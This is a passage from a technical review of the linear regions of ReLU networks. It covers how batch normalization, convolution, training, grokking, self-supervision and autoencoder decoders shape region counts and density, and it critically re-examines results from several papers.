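A polygon in a slice therefore does not necessarily correspond to a single class. A decision boundary that cuts through the polygon around a test image does not indicate a drawing error, and even a polygon with only one class on the slice may belong to a region that contains all ten classes.

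### Why batch normalization moves boundaries towards the data

Batch normalization takes each unit's sum, subtracts its average over a batch of training images and divides by its standard deviation. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, show what this does to the unit's boundary. Take a first-layer unit with weights w and write μ for the average it subtracts. The unit switches where w·x = μ, and the average squared distance from the training images to this boundary is

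the average of (w·x − μ)² / |w|²

The sum of squared differences from μ is smallest when μ is the mean. So for given weights, batch normalization moves the boundary to where its average squared distance from the data is smallest. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove a similar result for later layers, whose boundaries bend.

This result omits the learned shift that batch normalization normally adds to each sum, but they found that fixing the shift at zero hardly affected performance. With zero shift, each unit's sum averages to zero over the training images, so it must be positive for some images, turning the unit on, and negative for others, turning it off. Every unit's boundary therefore separates some training images from others, which may help to explain the fine, even regions in Zhang and Wu's pictures.

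Another consequence is that all first-layer boundaries pass through the average training image. In a network with two inputs, 50 lines through one point make only 100 wedges, compared with 1,276 polygons for 50 lines in general position. A slice that misses the average image does not show this pattern, just as a slice that misses the origin does not show the cones of a network without biases.

Batch normalization can concentrate unit boundaries around the data without labels or trained weights. Balestriero and Baraniuk counted the boundaries that pass through small balls around 100 CIFAR images and 100 random noise images with the same mean and variance, using a ResNet with random weights. Batch normalization concentrated boundaries around the CIFAR images but not around the noise. Some crowding around the data in a trained network with batch normalization is therefore not evidence of what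 the network has learned about the classes.

### Fully connected and convolutional networks

Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to compare a fully connected network with a convolutional one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The last column shows the number of regions per unit of area, which is 1 divided by the average region area.

| Network | Data set | Parameters | Regions | Average area | Regions per unit of area |
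|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | MNIST | 44,860 | 318 | 3.144 × 10^−4 | 3,180 |
| convolutional | MNIST | 39,780 | 8,814 | 1.134 × 10^−5 | 88,200 |
| fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 44,860 | 1,364 | 4.991 × 10^−4 | 2,000 |
| convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 39,780 | 28,222 | 3.54 × 10^−5 | 28,200 |

The convolutional network has far more regions even though it has slightly fewer parameters. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to weight sharing, which lets the same few weights cut the input space many times.

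The number of units may be the simpler explanation. Humayun and colleagues do not state this number, but the parameter counts limit the possibilities. A fully connected network with 784 inputs, three layers of 50 units and ten outputs has exactly 44,860 parameters and 150 units. The convolutional network has two convolutional layers and a layer of 50 units. It would have exactly 39,780 parameters if each convolutional layer applied a single 3 by 3 filter at all 784 positions. That design has 784 + 784 + 50 = 1,618 units, almost 11 times as many as the fully connected network, but other designs also fit the parameter count.

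The number of regions on a plane grows roughly with the square of the number of units, so 11 times as many units would suggest about 116 times as many regions. The actual ratios of regions per area are 28 for MNIST and 14 for Fashion-MNIST. By this estimate, the extra units can account for the whole gap, and a convolutional unit contributes fewer regions to the slice than a fully connected one. Units whose input patches are always black could be part of the reason. Novak and colleagues found a similarly dominant effect of size in 2,160 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The number of units influenced the number of switches so strongly that switches alone could not predict which networks generalised well.

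Weight sharing lets a convolutional network have so many units with so few parameters, so the two explanations overlap. Testing whether convolution has any effect beyond the number of units would require comparing the convolutional network with a fully connected network of about 1,600 units, which needs around a million parameters.

The raw counts are also misleading between data sets, because the windows differ in area. Multiplying each count by its average region area gives a window of area 0.1 for both MNIST networks, 0.68 for the fully connected Fashion-MNIST network and 1.0 for the convolutional one. Both networks therefore have fewer regions per unit of area on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, even though their raw counts are three to four times as high. The two Fashion-MNIST windows should have the same area, since Humayun and colleagues report using the same slice and window for both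 networks on each data set. Unless their averages leave out some polygons, the ratio of 14 between the average areas is a better comparison for Fashion-MNIST than the ratio of 21 between the counts.

Humayun and colleagues also report that the convolutional networks' polygons are less elongated, measured by the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between two corners. These ratios average between 140 million and about a billion. A few hundred or a few thousand polygons formed by random lines would almost never produce such averages. Rounding errors, which can leave two corners almost on top of each other, are a more likely source. One such polygon can dominate an average, so the median would be a better measure of shape.

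### Images from the decision boundary

Since SplineCam computes the decision boundary on a slice exactly, we can pick points on it and display them as images. Humayun and colleagues did this for a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, at the boundary between tops and trousers. The images have recognisable features of both, which the researchers take as a sign of a good local decision function. They also sampled the boundary between 2 and 3 for a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Some of these images clearly look like a 3, so the researchers suggest the boundary there could be suboptimal.

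The ambiguous images are weaker evidence than they seem, because a boundary point between a top and a pair of trousers on such a plane blends both garments whatever the network has learned. The network determines only the proportions of the blend. A sample is more informative when one image dominates it, because the boundary then runs close to an image that a person could easily classify.

In the MNIST example, the network also misclassifies one of the displayed 3s as a 2. If the plane contains another 3 that the network classifies correctly, the boundary has to cross the line between them. Points on that line are blends of the two 3s and can easily look like a clear 3, so the odd samples may reveal little beyond the misclassification itself.

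Some pictures contain lines that are easy to mistake for decision boundaries. Humayun and colleagues marked every point where a VGG11 trained on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet gives any two classes equal probability. There are 19,900 pairs of classes, and a line for one pair is a decision boundary only where those two classes have the highest scores. In their four windows, all around training images that the network classifies with high confidence, the denser partitions contain more of these lines. They also note that among their three slices through cat photographs, a more strongly curved decision boundary goes with more regions. Both patterns are plausible, but each rests on only three or four pictures.

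### The effect of data augmentation

Humayun and colleagues also tested whether data augmentation changes the partition. They trained VGG11 and the larger VGG16 on TinyImageNet with and without augmentation, and computed the regions on randomly oriented squares around 90 test images. Augmentation clearly increased region density in VGG11. The difference was smaller in VGG16, where density was higher overall.

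They interpret the higher density around test images as a sign of better generalisation, meaning better performance on new images. But higher density did not mean higher accuracy for the two networks trained with augmentation. Both reached about 51%, although VGG16 had denser regions.

Novak and colleagues found apparently the opposite in fully connected networks, where augmentation improved generalisation and reduced the number of unit switches around images. They counted switches along a path that shifts an image sideways, and their augmentation used shifts and mirror images. Training on shifted copies favours similar responses along this path. The squares in the SplineCam experiment have random directions, which mostly add faint noise. The two results are compatible because augmentation could reduce switching along shifts and increase it in random directions in the same network. Testing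 this would require comparing both kinds of direction around the same images.

### Whether regions are larger near real images

Researchers also disagree about whether a classifier's regions are larger or smaller near real images than elsewhere.

| Source | Network | Measure | Compared with real images | Larger regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | fully connected, MNIST | unit switches along ellipses | mixtures of training images | near images |
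| Zhang and Wu | fully connected, MNIST | largest ball in the region | points at the decision boundary | near images |
| Humayun and colleagues | convolutional, CIFAR-10 | average area on random squares | five random locations | away from images |
| Hanin and Rolnick | fully connected, MNIST | distance to the nearest boundary | random noise | similar |

The choice of measure could in principle reverse the answer. The size of the ball depends only on how narrow a region is, while boundaries in a randomly oriented slice appear about 20 times as far away as they are. A long region between two close boundaries can therefore have a tiny ball but a large area in the slice.

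However, this cannot explain why Novak and colleagues disagree with Humayun and colleagues, because the number of switches along a path is closely related to the areas of the polygons on a slice. If lines are placed randomly in a plane and a path crosses ν of them per unit of length, there are about 0.79ν² polygons per unit of area. Fewer switches should therefore go with larger polygons, if both measurements use similar directions.

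The type of network does not fully explain the differing results either. Hanin and Rolnick used fully connected MNIST networks, as Novak and colleagues and Zhang and Wu did, but found similar distances to the nearest boundary at training images, test images and random points. Still, the only result in favour of smaller regions near images comes from a convolutional network on a harder data set. None of the four papers applies both the ball and the slice measure to the same network.

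Differences in what the papers mean by "away from the data" explain more of the disagreement. Novak and colleagues and Zhang and Wu looked between the classes, where the prediction has to change. Humayun and colleagues chose random locations, where the training data doesn't require the scores to bend. All three papers would be right if region density were highest between the classes, lower at the images and lowest at remote random locations.

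*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) supports the point about classes with a different data set, on breast cancer. Training reduced the number of unit switches along straight lines between data points of the same class and increased it between points of different classes.

Distance from the origin could explain the low density at random locations. In a network without biases, doubling an input doesn't change its activation pattern. A square around 2x therefore shows the same picture as a square half as wide around x, so its polygons have four times the area. Özkan and Hirsch prove that in wide untrained networks with random biases, the expected density of boundaries also falls with distance from the origin and depends only on that distance. Random locations farther out than the images would therefore have larger regions even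 before training. Humayun and colleagues do not report how far out their random locations were. Hanin and Rolnick gave their random points the same mean and variance as the training data at every pixel, which puts them at about the same distance as real images on average, and found no clear difference between the two.

This concern does not undermine the result of Novak and colleagues. Their networks had no biases, so an input's region depends only on its direction from the origin. But they scaled all images to the same distance from the origin, and an ellipse through three of them stays close to that distance if the images are about equally far apart. Equal steps along the ellipse are then roughly equal changes of direction, so the geometry alone would not produce a drop in switches near each image.

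Gaines and Bi observed that regions containing data points have more neighbours on average than regions without any. This seems to suggest that regions are larger near data, but it may have nothing to do with the data. Any point, even a random one, is more likely to fall into a large region than a small one, and large regions tend to have more sides. In a plane cut by random lines, the average polygon has 4 sides, but the polygon around a randomly chosen point has 4.9 on average. Comparing the regions around data points with those around random points, instead of with all other regions, would control for this effect.

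A decisive experiment would apply both the ball and the slice measure to a single network at real images, between the classes, and at noise images at the same distance from the origin. It would also have to specify how long the network had trained. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that Humayun and others later found that the number of regions near the data drops significantly in the final phase of training.

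## How the regions change during training

Before training, a network's weights are random, so its partition is too. Training can then move every unit boundary. Some researchers track these changes by counting the regions on a whole line or plane, while others measure region density near individual images. The counts barely change, but the density near images can rise and fall considerably.

### Counts on lines and planes

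Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They counted regions on infinite planes through the origin and two random training images, and averaged over ten training runs with five planes each. For a network with N units, the count started near N²/2, which is about 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. It dipped slightly early in training, then recovered, but never grew exponentially.

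An untrained deep network with N units divides a plane into about N²/2 regions, about as many as a single layer of N units, whose boundaries are N straight lines. Hanin and Rolnick found the same small dip and recovery in the number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image, where the number stays close to N.

### Why the count stays low

Hanin and Rolnick explain these numbers by how often a single unit can switch. In a network with one input x, let s(x) be the sum in a late-layer unit before its bias b is added. The graph of s(x) is a zigzag, and the unit switches wherever s(x) = −b.

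Suppose the zigzag has a slope of 2 or −2 everywhere and turns 100 times per unit of length, so each stretch rises or falls by only 0.02. If −b lies within that range, the unit switches 100 times per unit of length, and otherwise never. If −b is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length 1, the chance that it lies within the zigzag's range is 0.02, so the expected number of switches is 100 × 0.02 = 2. A zigzag with the same slope and only ten turns covers a range of 0.2, so the expected number is again 10 × 0.2 = 2.

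In general, the expected number of switches per unit of length is at most the steepest slope times the highest probability density of the bias. Extra layers matter only if they make the slopes steeper. With N units, the number of regions on a line is therefore roughly proportional to N. For n inputs, and at least as many units as inputs, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

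(TN)^n / n!

where T is a constant that depends on the slopes and the bias densities. (The bound applies to cubes above a certain size.)

A network can exceed this only with very steep slopes or precisely tuned biases. The zigzag networks used to demonstrate the power of depth are tuned in this way, and they are fragile. Hanin and Rolnick took a network with only 3n + 4 units whose output has 2^n teeth. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

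The theorem is about averages over random weights and assumes that slopes and bias densities stay bounded. Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees this during training, since gradient descent could in principle tune the biases. The evidence for trained networks comes from experiments, including some on tasks where extra regions should help.

### Learning random labels

Memorising random labels requires a very irregular function, because the network must give neighbouring points unrelated labels. Hanin and Rolnick replaced varying shares of the MNIST labels with random ones and trained networks with three layers of 32 units. The number of regions on a line, averaged over 40 training runs and 100 lines, started near 96, the number of units, and rose only slightly more when more labels were random. The upper limit for this architecture is 33³ = 35,937.

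They also trained the same architecture on random points in the plane with random binary labels. The count started near 96²/2 = 4,608 and again grew by no more than a small factor. Changing the learning rate or the initial scale of the weights made little difference. On the hardest version of the task, the network largely failed to learn, and the count did not rise as it had on the easier versions.

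Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, trained this architecture for much longer, also on random points with random labels. The table gives their region counts.

| Training points | Before training | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,176 | 1,749 | 2,455 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,549 | 2,771 | 4,212 |
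| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,244 | 2,195 | 3,138 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,423 | 1,324 | 1,953 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 325 | 143 | 605 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 79 | 80 | 35 |

With 500 points, the count grew to 3.7 times its initial value, far from exponential growth. With 2,000 points, accuracy dropped, and with 10,000 points, almost all the regions disappeared, leaving 35. Each unit that switches in the counted area adds at least one region, so at most 34 of the 96 units still switched there. Qi and Wei conclude that the task had exceeded what the network could express. A plausible explanation for the lost regions is that a network that cannot memorise random labels does best by predicting about 50% everywhere, which is a constant output and needs no bends.

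A low region count can therefore mean that a network found a simple solution or that it failed, and only its accuracy shows which. The six initial counts are almost identical, which suggests that all six runs started from the same random weights. The collapse is too large to be due to chance in those weights, but it would take repeated runs with different weights to tell whether 500 points produce more regions than 1,000.

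### Region size around individual images

Hanin and Rolnick found that during training on MNIST, the average distance to the nearest unit boundary first grew quickly and then shrank more slowly. They speculate that the network first learns general patterns, which need only large regions, and later fits small regions to individual images. However, they found similar distances at training images and at random points, which counts against this explanation. If the later shrinking came mainly from memorising training images, it should be strongest around those images, although an average could hide an effect limited to a few of them.

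In the SplineCam paper, Humayun and colleagues trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and various widths on MNIST for 50 epochs. For each of 25 training and 25 test images, they computed the average region area on a small square around the image. The areas were smallest in the first epoch, then grew, and then slowly shrank, consistent with the distances Hanin and Rolnick measured. In the narrower networks, the averages fell into two groups, one with much larger regions than the other. The group with larger regions disappeared at widths of 64 units or more.

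In networks with at least 32 units per layer, a few training images had much smaller regions around them than any test image. Humayun and colleagues read this as possible memorisation, but 25 images of each kind are too few to confirm it. Even if training made no difference, the three smallest average region sizes among the 50 images would all belong to training images about 12% of the time. The effect appeared at several widths, but if the same images were used each time, the cause could be that some of them are unusual. A better test would be to train several networks with a particular image and several without it, then compare the regions around that image. Each group should include different random seeds (initial weights and data orders), because regions also differ between networks trained on the same data.

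Humayun and colleagues got different results on CIFAR-10, where they trained eight-layer convolutional networks of three widths. Around most training images, the average area of the regions shrank throughout training, without growing first. It also shrank around test images. At five random locations, it fell considerably in the narrowest network but much less in the widest. They suggest that CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST and so requires much denser regions than the network has early in training. But they changed the type of network along with the data set, so either could explain the difference. Training a convolutional network on MNIST and measuring the average area in the same way would help to separate the two.

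### How a stable count allows movement

The number of regions on a whole plane can stay stable while the regions near the data change a lot. The simplest example is a network with a single layer, whose region boundaries on a plane are straight lines. Training can move all of these lines towards the images or away from them without changing the number of regions, as long as the lines stay in general position.

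In deeper networks the total number of regions can change, but doubling all the biases, for example, only scales up the whole partition about the origin. The number of regions in a small window around an image could then change a lot, while the number in a whole plane through the origin would stay the same.

The length of training also matters. Hanin and Rolnick's plane counts cover 20 epochs, or about 9,400 training steps with 60,000 images and batches of 128. The movement described next begins after about 10,000 steps, but in a network that had only 1,000 training images and had by then processed each one about 2,000 times.

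### Boundaries that gather at the decision boundary

In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly but becomes accurate on new data only much later. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, report a related delay in robustness, in which networks start to classify adversarial examples correctly long after test accuracy has levelled off. They link both delays to a late change in the partition.

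To follow this change, they needed a measure of region density that is fast enough to compute at thousands of points during training. It works as follows:

1. Choose 25 random perpendicular directions at an image and take a small step of length r forwards and backwards along each. This gives 50 points around the image.
2. Run all 50 points through the network.
3. Count the units that are on for some of these points and off for others.

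Every unit counted this way does switch near the image, but the method can miss a unit in a later layer that switches between the points and has the same state at all 50. The count is therefore a lower limit on the number of boundaries near the image. The method also counts boundaries, not regions, and ten flat boundaries can make anywhere from 11 to 1,024 regions. Humayun and colleagues compared the measure with exact SplineCam counts around 500 MNIST images at 20 stages of training, and the two changed similarly.

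The main example is a fully connected network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Region density around the images fell at first, rose while the network was fitting the training data, and began to fall again after about 10,000 steps. Accuracy on adversarial examples started to rise at about the same time.

During the second fall, density also decreased at random points, so the boundaries were not simply spreading from the images into the rest of the space. SplineCam drawings on a plane through three training images show that many boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the images. Units in deeper layers contributed most, because their boundaries can bend to follow the decision boundary more closely.

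For a similar network with larger initial weights, Humayun and colleagues give exact region counts in four windows of equal area, late in training. The two windows near the decision boundary contain 123,156 and 88,362 regions, about three times as many as the two farther away, which contain 33,273 and 32,018. These counts come from one moment in one network. Showing that the region boundaries moved there would also require counts from the same windows earlier in training, and counts from an untrained network would show how much the windows differ before any learning. The drawings from successive stages of training are better evidence of movement than these counts.

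They observed the same late fall in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a similar pattern in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The language model uses a smooth activation function, so it has no exact regions, but the method can still count sign changes. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy began to rise after 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy after 200,000.

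Wider and deeper networks reached the late phase sooner, as did networks trained on more images. Increasing the number of randomly labelled images delayed this phase, so density kept rising for longer before it fell. This fits the idea that memorisation keeps boundaries near the training images.

Networks with batch normalization are an exception to the "always" in the paper's title. In these networks, delayed robustness did not appear or came much later, and in a ResNet trained on the full ImageNet, density kept increasing. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization's tendency to place boundaries close to the data. They note that nearly all modern high-performing networks use it, so the late movement may be uncommon in ordinary image classifiers.

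It is also unclear whether the movement causes the robustness. Large regions around an image do not by themselves protect it, since the predicted class can change within a region. Robustness also requires the class scores to change slowly near the image. Humayun and colleagues suggest that boundaries gather where the predicted class changes because the scores have to bend most there, but they say they do not know why this happens so late.

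### A smoothed measure of density

Patel and Montúfar take up these questions in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They add a little random noise to every bias and compute how much boundary there is, on average, per unit of volume around a point. Averaging over the data gives what they call the local complexity. Let z be a unit's sum without its bias. The unit contributes approximately

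(the length of the gradient of z) × (the density of the noisy bias at the value where the unit switches)

if some path of units that are on connects it to the output, and nothing otherwise. The product of slope and bias density is the same one that limits the number of switches in Hanin and Rolnick's argument. Here the noise is added around the biases of one particular network, so the result describes that network and not an average over random ones.

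The noise blurs each boundary. Noise of 0.05 typically shifts a first-layer unit's boundary by about 0.05 if the unit's weight vector has length 1, and by about 0.5 if it has length 0.1. Dividing a unit's weights and bias by ten and compensating in the next layer changes neither the network's function nor any boundary, but it cuts the unit's contribution to local complexity at its boundary to a tenth and can raise it far away. Counting sign changes avoids this problem. The late fall in density appears with both measures, so blurring is unlikely to be its only cause.

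Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity limits the output's average steepness over the data. The limit also depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a change. If this amplification stays fixed, fewer boundaries near the data mean a flatter output and fewer adversarial examples.

Patel and Montúfar's experiments only partly agree with this. They trained networks with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images. With initial weights twice the usual size, local complexity and average steepness fell together late in training, and adversarial accuracy rose. With initial weights of the usual size, local complexity still fell and adversarial accuracy still rose, but the output sometimes became steeper. They traced the increase in steepness to greater amplification in the later layers, and found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment eight times. The theorem still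 holds in these networks, but it does not explain why they became more robust.

They also connect local complexity to the number of independent input directions a layer responds to, and prove that each quantity limits the other. In networks trained to map one set of random vectors to another, the two fell together. Over six runs, their correlation was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. The relationship was more complicated on MNIST.

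The two groups disagree about weight decay. Patel and Montúfar found that stronger weight decay made the late fall in local complexity happen earlier and left local complexity lower at the end of training. Humayun and colleagues found no consistent effect on the timing, and strong weight decay often delayed the fall or removed it. The two groups used different networks, and Patel and Montúfar's had a single hidden layer of 1,000 units in this experiment. But weight decay also shrinks the weights, which widens the blur in Patel and Montúfar's measure and could lower local complexity even if no boundary moves. Counting sign changes in the same networks would show whether this happens.

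### Training with and without labels

Most of these experiments use labelled images. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* compares seven ways to train an image encoder, using the same encoder for every method on a given data set. Three use labels. One of these is an ordinary classifier, and the other two, triplet loss and SupCon, train the encoder to give images of the same class similar outputs. The remaining four, SimCLR, MoCo, SimSiam and BYOL, are self-supervised, meaning they learn without labels. They make two altered copies of each image and train the encoder to give both copies similar outputs. Only SimCLR and MoCo also push the outputs for different images apart.

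After 100 epochs, the researchers used SplineCam to count the regions on a plane through three images from different classes.

| Method | Uses labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| classifier | yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| triplet loss | yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | yes | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
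| SimCLR | no | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | no | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | no | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | no | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

The paper concludes that self-supervised methods need substantially fewer regions for comparable accuracy. Differences in window size can't explain the gap, because multiplying each count by its average region area gives windows that differ by at most about a quarter within each data set. But the self-supervised encoders were also less accurate. The fairest comparison in the paper is between SupCon and SimCLR at nearly equal accuracy on MNIST. SupCon had 7,200 regions when it reached 83.7%, and SimCLR had 4,297 at 83.5%, a ratio of 1.7, compared with 2.6 at the end of training.

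All the MNIST accuracies are low, since Zhang and Wu's fully connected classifiers reached about 98% on the same data set. The training images included mirrored and cropped versions, and mirroring digits may have made the task needlessly hard. The gap in region counts might not remain in encoders that perform well.

The proposed explanation is that training a network to give two copies of an image similar outputs merges regions, while training it to push the outputs of different images apart splits them. The results on MNIST fit this explanation, since SimSiam and BYOL, which never push different images apart, have the fewest regions. The results on Fashion-MNIST do not, because BYOL has more than twice as many regions as SimCLR, which does push them apart.

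SupCon's region count rose by 137% on MNIST and by 63% on Fashion-MNIST within the first ten epochs, while the counts for self-supervised methods fell early in training. These changes are much larger than those Hanin and Rolnick found on infinite planes, as one would expect if boundaries move into or out of a limited window.

Measuring how far labels add regions and self-supervision removes them requires comparing each trained encoder with the same encoder before training, in the same window. The table gives one count per method and no measure of spread, so ranking the methods also requires several random seeds and several planes for each. Seeds matter most for the smaller differences, such as the 77-region difference between SimSiam and BYOL on MNIST.

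## Reading the regions of an autoencoder

An autoencoder has two partitions to draw, because the encoder divides the space of images into regions and the decoder divides the latent space. If an MNIST autoencoder has a two-dimensional latent space, we can draw the decoder's whole partition with any method for two-input networks. The encoder has 784 inputs, so we can only draw its partition on a slice.

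### How the two partitions fit together

The encoder maps each image to a point in latent space, called the image's code. Inside one encoder region, the code of an image x is z = Ex + e, where E is a 2 × 784 matrix. The decoder's units act as later layers of the whole network, so their boundaries cut the encoder's regions into smaller ones and give the whole autoencoder a finer partition of image space. Lei, Luo and colleagues (2018) drew both partitions for one autoencoder in *Geometric Understanding of Deep Learning*, and the subdivision is easy to see.

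The polygons in the latent plane do not correspond one to one to regions in image space, because a continuous map from 784 dimensions to two must give many images the same code, and those images can lie in different encoder regions.

*Deep Autoencoders* (Cosentino, Balestriero and Aazhang, 2020) draws the partition of a whole autoencoder in two dimensions, once with biases and once without. It also draws the surfaces that two decoders produce in three-dimensional space, with the region borders in red. All these networks have random weights, so the drawings show how the partition works but don't show anything an autoencoder has learned.

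### Equal polygons, unequal areas

Suppose a decoder turns a code (z1, z2) into an image of three pixels. It has one ReLU unit, m = max(0, z1 − 1), and a skip connection that passes the code on to the output:

x1 = z1 + 5m

x2 = z2 + 5m

x3 = 8m

The unit switches at z1 = 1, so the latent plane has two regions. In each region the decoder computes an affine function Az + c, which maps any polygon in the region to a flat polygon in image space. The two flat pieces meet where z1 = 1, so the decoded images form a surface like a sheet of paper with one crease. A decoder for MNIST produces the same kind of surface in 784 dimensions, with many more creases.

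The pieces can differ greatly in size. Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk (2020), in *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks*, prove that the area of a piece is the area of its latent polygon times

√det(AᵀA)

This number is the region's stretching factor. With two latent dimensions, A has two columns, a1 and a2, and

det(AᵀA) = |a1|²|a2|² − (a1·a2)²

The decoder maps a latent square of side 1 to a parallelogram with sides a1 and a2, and the factor is the area of this parallelogram. The table compares two latent squares of this size in the example, both with z2 between 0 and 1.

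| Latent square | a1 | a2 | det(AᵀA) | Stretching factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 from 0 to 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 × 1 − 0² = 1 | 1 |
| z1 from 1 to 2 | (6, 5, 8) | (0, 1, 0) | 125 × 1 − 5² = 100 | 10 |

The squares look identical in a drawing of the latent plane, but the second covers ten times as much of the surface.

The factor does not measure how sharply the surface folds. In the example, the two pieces meet at a crease of about 53 degrees. Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk derived such angles from the region maps and measured them in decoders with random weights. Most were much smaller than the angles between randomly chosen planes, because neighbouring regions have mostly the same units on and off, and so have similar maps. In a small network trained to follow a curve in the plane, the larger angles occurred mainly where the curve bends.

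### The density of generated images

People also use decoders to generate new images, by choosing codes at random and decoding them. The stretching factor determines how densely these images cover the surface. Let p(z) be the probability density of the codes. A small patch of latent area δ around z receives a probability of about p(z)δ. The decoder spreads that probability over an area of √det(AᵀA) × δ, so the density on the surface is

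p(z) / √det(AᵀA)

If we choose codes uniformly from the two squares in the example, half come from each square. The density is 0.5 on the first piece and 0.05 on the second.

The formula assumes that no two codes produce the same image, which is false where the decoder flattens a region. If only one unit in some decoder layer is on, a polygon collapses to a line segment or a point, and det(AᵀA) is zero. Some papers calculate the factor as the product of the nonzero singular values of A (the amounts by which A stretches space along perpendicular directions). For a polygon that collapses to a segment, this product is a ratio of lengths instead of areas, so it can't be compared with the factors of other regions.

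Balestriero and colleagues used the factor to explain why some generators fail. They trained a GAN, a generator trained to produce outputs that a second network mistakes for real data, on points from 25 separate clusters. Because the generator is continuous, its surface has to cross the gaps between clusters. To put few points there, it must stretch a narrow strip of latent space across each gap. The factors in the trained generator ranged from 0.002 to 55, but this wasn't enough stretching to keep it from producing points between the clusters.

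Humayun, Amara and colleagues later drew the exact partition of a generator with two latent dimensions and three outputs, and coloured each region by its factor (*What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, 2024). They then generated samples from uniformly distributed codes and estimated the samples' density separately. The density was lowest where the factor was highest, as the formula predicts. This agreement confirms the calculation, but it does not show that the generator had learned its data well, because the formula also holds for random weights.

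They also applied the factor to Stable Diffusion, a large image generator that ends with a decoder. The decoder's activation functions are smooth, so it has no exact regions, and they used its best affine approximation at each point instead. They examined a slice of the latent space through the codes of a generated cat, dog and fox. Inside the triangle formed by the three codes, the decoded images were legible, though some had flaws. Farther out, the images were increasingly broken, yet the factor was lower than inside the triangle.

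An image's likelihood depends on the numerator p(z) as well as the factor. The broken images have lower factors than the legible ones, which alone would make them more likely, but the generator rarely produces codes that far out, so their p(z) is small. Even in a simple case, the numerator can matter more than the factor. If codes follow a standard normal distribution, their density at distance 3 from the origin is about 1% of the density at the origin.

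The factor also varies with the amount of fine detail in an image. Humayun and colleagues altered 10,000 photographs in 16 ways. Changes that removed fine detail or narrowed the colour range lowered the factor at the photographs' codes, while changes that added fine-grained noise raised it. A difference in the factor between two parts of the latent space may therefore reflect how detailed the images are more than how well the decoder has learned them.

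*Geometric Decoupling* (2026) diagnoses instability in image generators using the factor and a measure called local complexity, which it defines as the rate at which the direction of greatest stretching turns as the code moves. Humayun and colleagues use the same term for the number of regions near a code, so values from the two papers are not comparable.

The factor can also correct uneven sampling. In the three-pixel example, choosing codes from the second square ten times as often as from the first would spread the images evenly over the surface. MaGNET does this for trained generators, and a related method samples more often from either the densely or the sparsely covered parts. In their 2024 review, Balestriero and colleagues point out that MaGNET assumes the generator has learned a good approximation of the real data. If the surface contains unrealistic images, sampling evenly will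 produce more of them.

### Changes that survive reconstruction

For the whole autoencoder, we substitute the code into the decoder's map. The reconstruction of x is

A(Ex + e) + c = AEx + (Ae + c)

For MNIST with two latent dimensions, AE is a 784 by 784 matrix with 614,656 entries. But A has only two columns and E only two rows, so 3,136 numbers determine every entry, and the rank of AE is at most 2. All reconstructions within a region therefore lie on a single plane. In general, the rank can't exceed the number of latent dimensions, and Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk show that it can be lower if a ReLU layer has too few active units.

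We can display each row of E and each column of A as an image. A row of E is the gradient of one code coordinate with respect to the 784 pixels, which we compute by backpropagation. To compute a column of A, we move the code slightly along one latent axis without leaving the region, and divide the change in the decoded image by the size of the step. The column shows which pixels become brighter or darker as that coordinate increases.

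Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk displayed such columns for MNIST generators with ten latent dimensions. Some were GANs, and others were the decoders of variational autoencoders, which are trained so that their codes follow a chosen distribution, usually a normal one. Looking at one column per digit, they judged by eye that the columns seemed to rotate a 7 to the right, lengthen the tail of a 5, rotate a 9 to the left and shift a 0 upward. The columns of the variational autoencoders were smoother than those of the GANs, which fits the blurry images that variational autoencoders often produce.

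A single column depends on an arbitrary choice of latent coordinates. If we rotate all the codes and build the opposite rotation into the decoder, the autoencoder computes the same function but has different columns. The product AE does not change, so it is a better description of what the network does.

A singular value decomposition of AE finds the input changes that affect the output most. It pairs each input direction v with an output direction u and a strength s, so adding a small εv to the digit changes the reconstruction by εsu. Both v and u can be drawn as 28 by 28 pictures. With two latent dimensions, at most two pairs have a strength above zero. An input change perpendicular to the v's of these pairs does not change the reconstruction as long as the image stays in its region.

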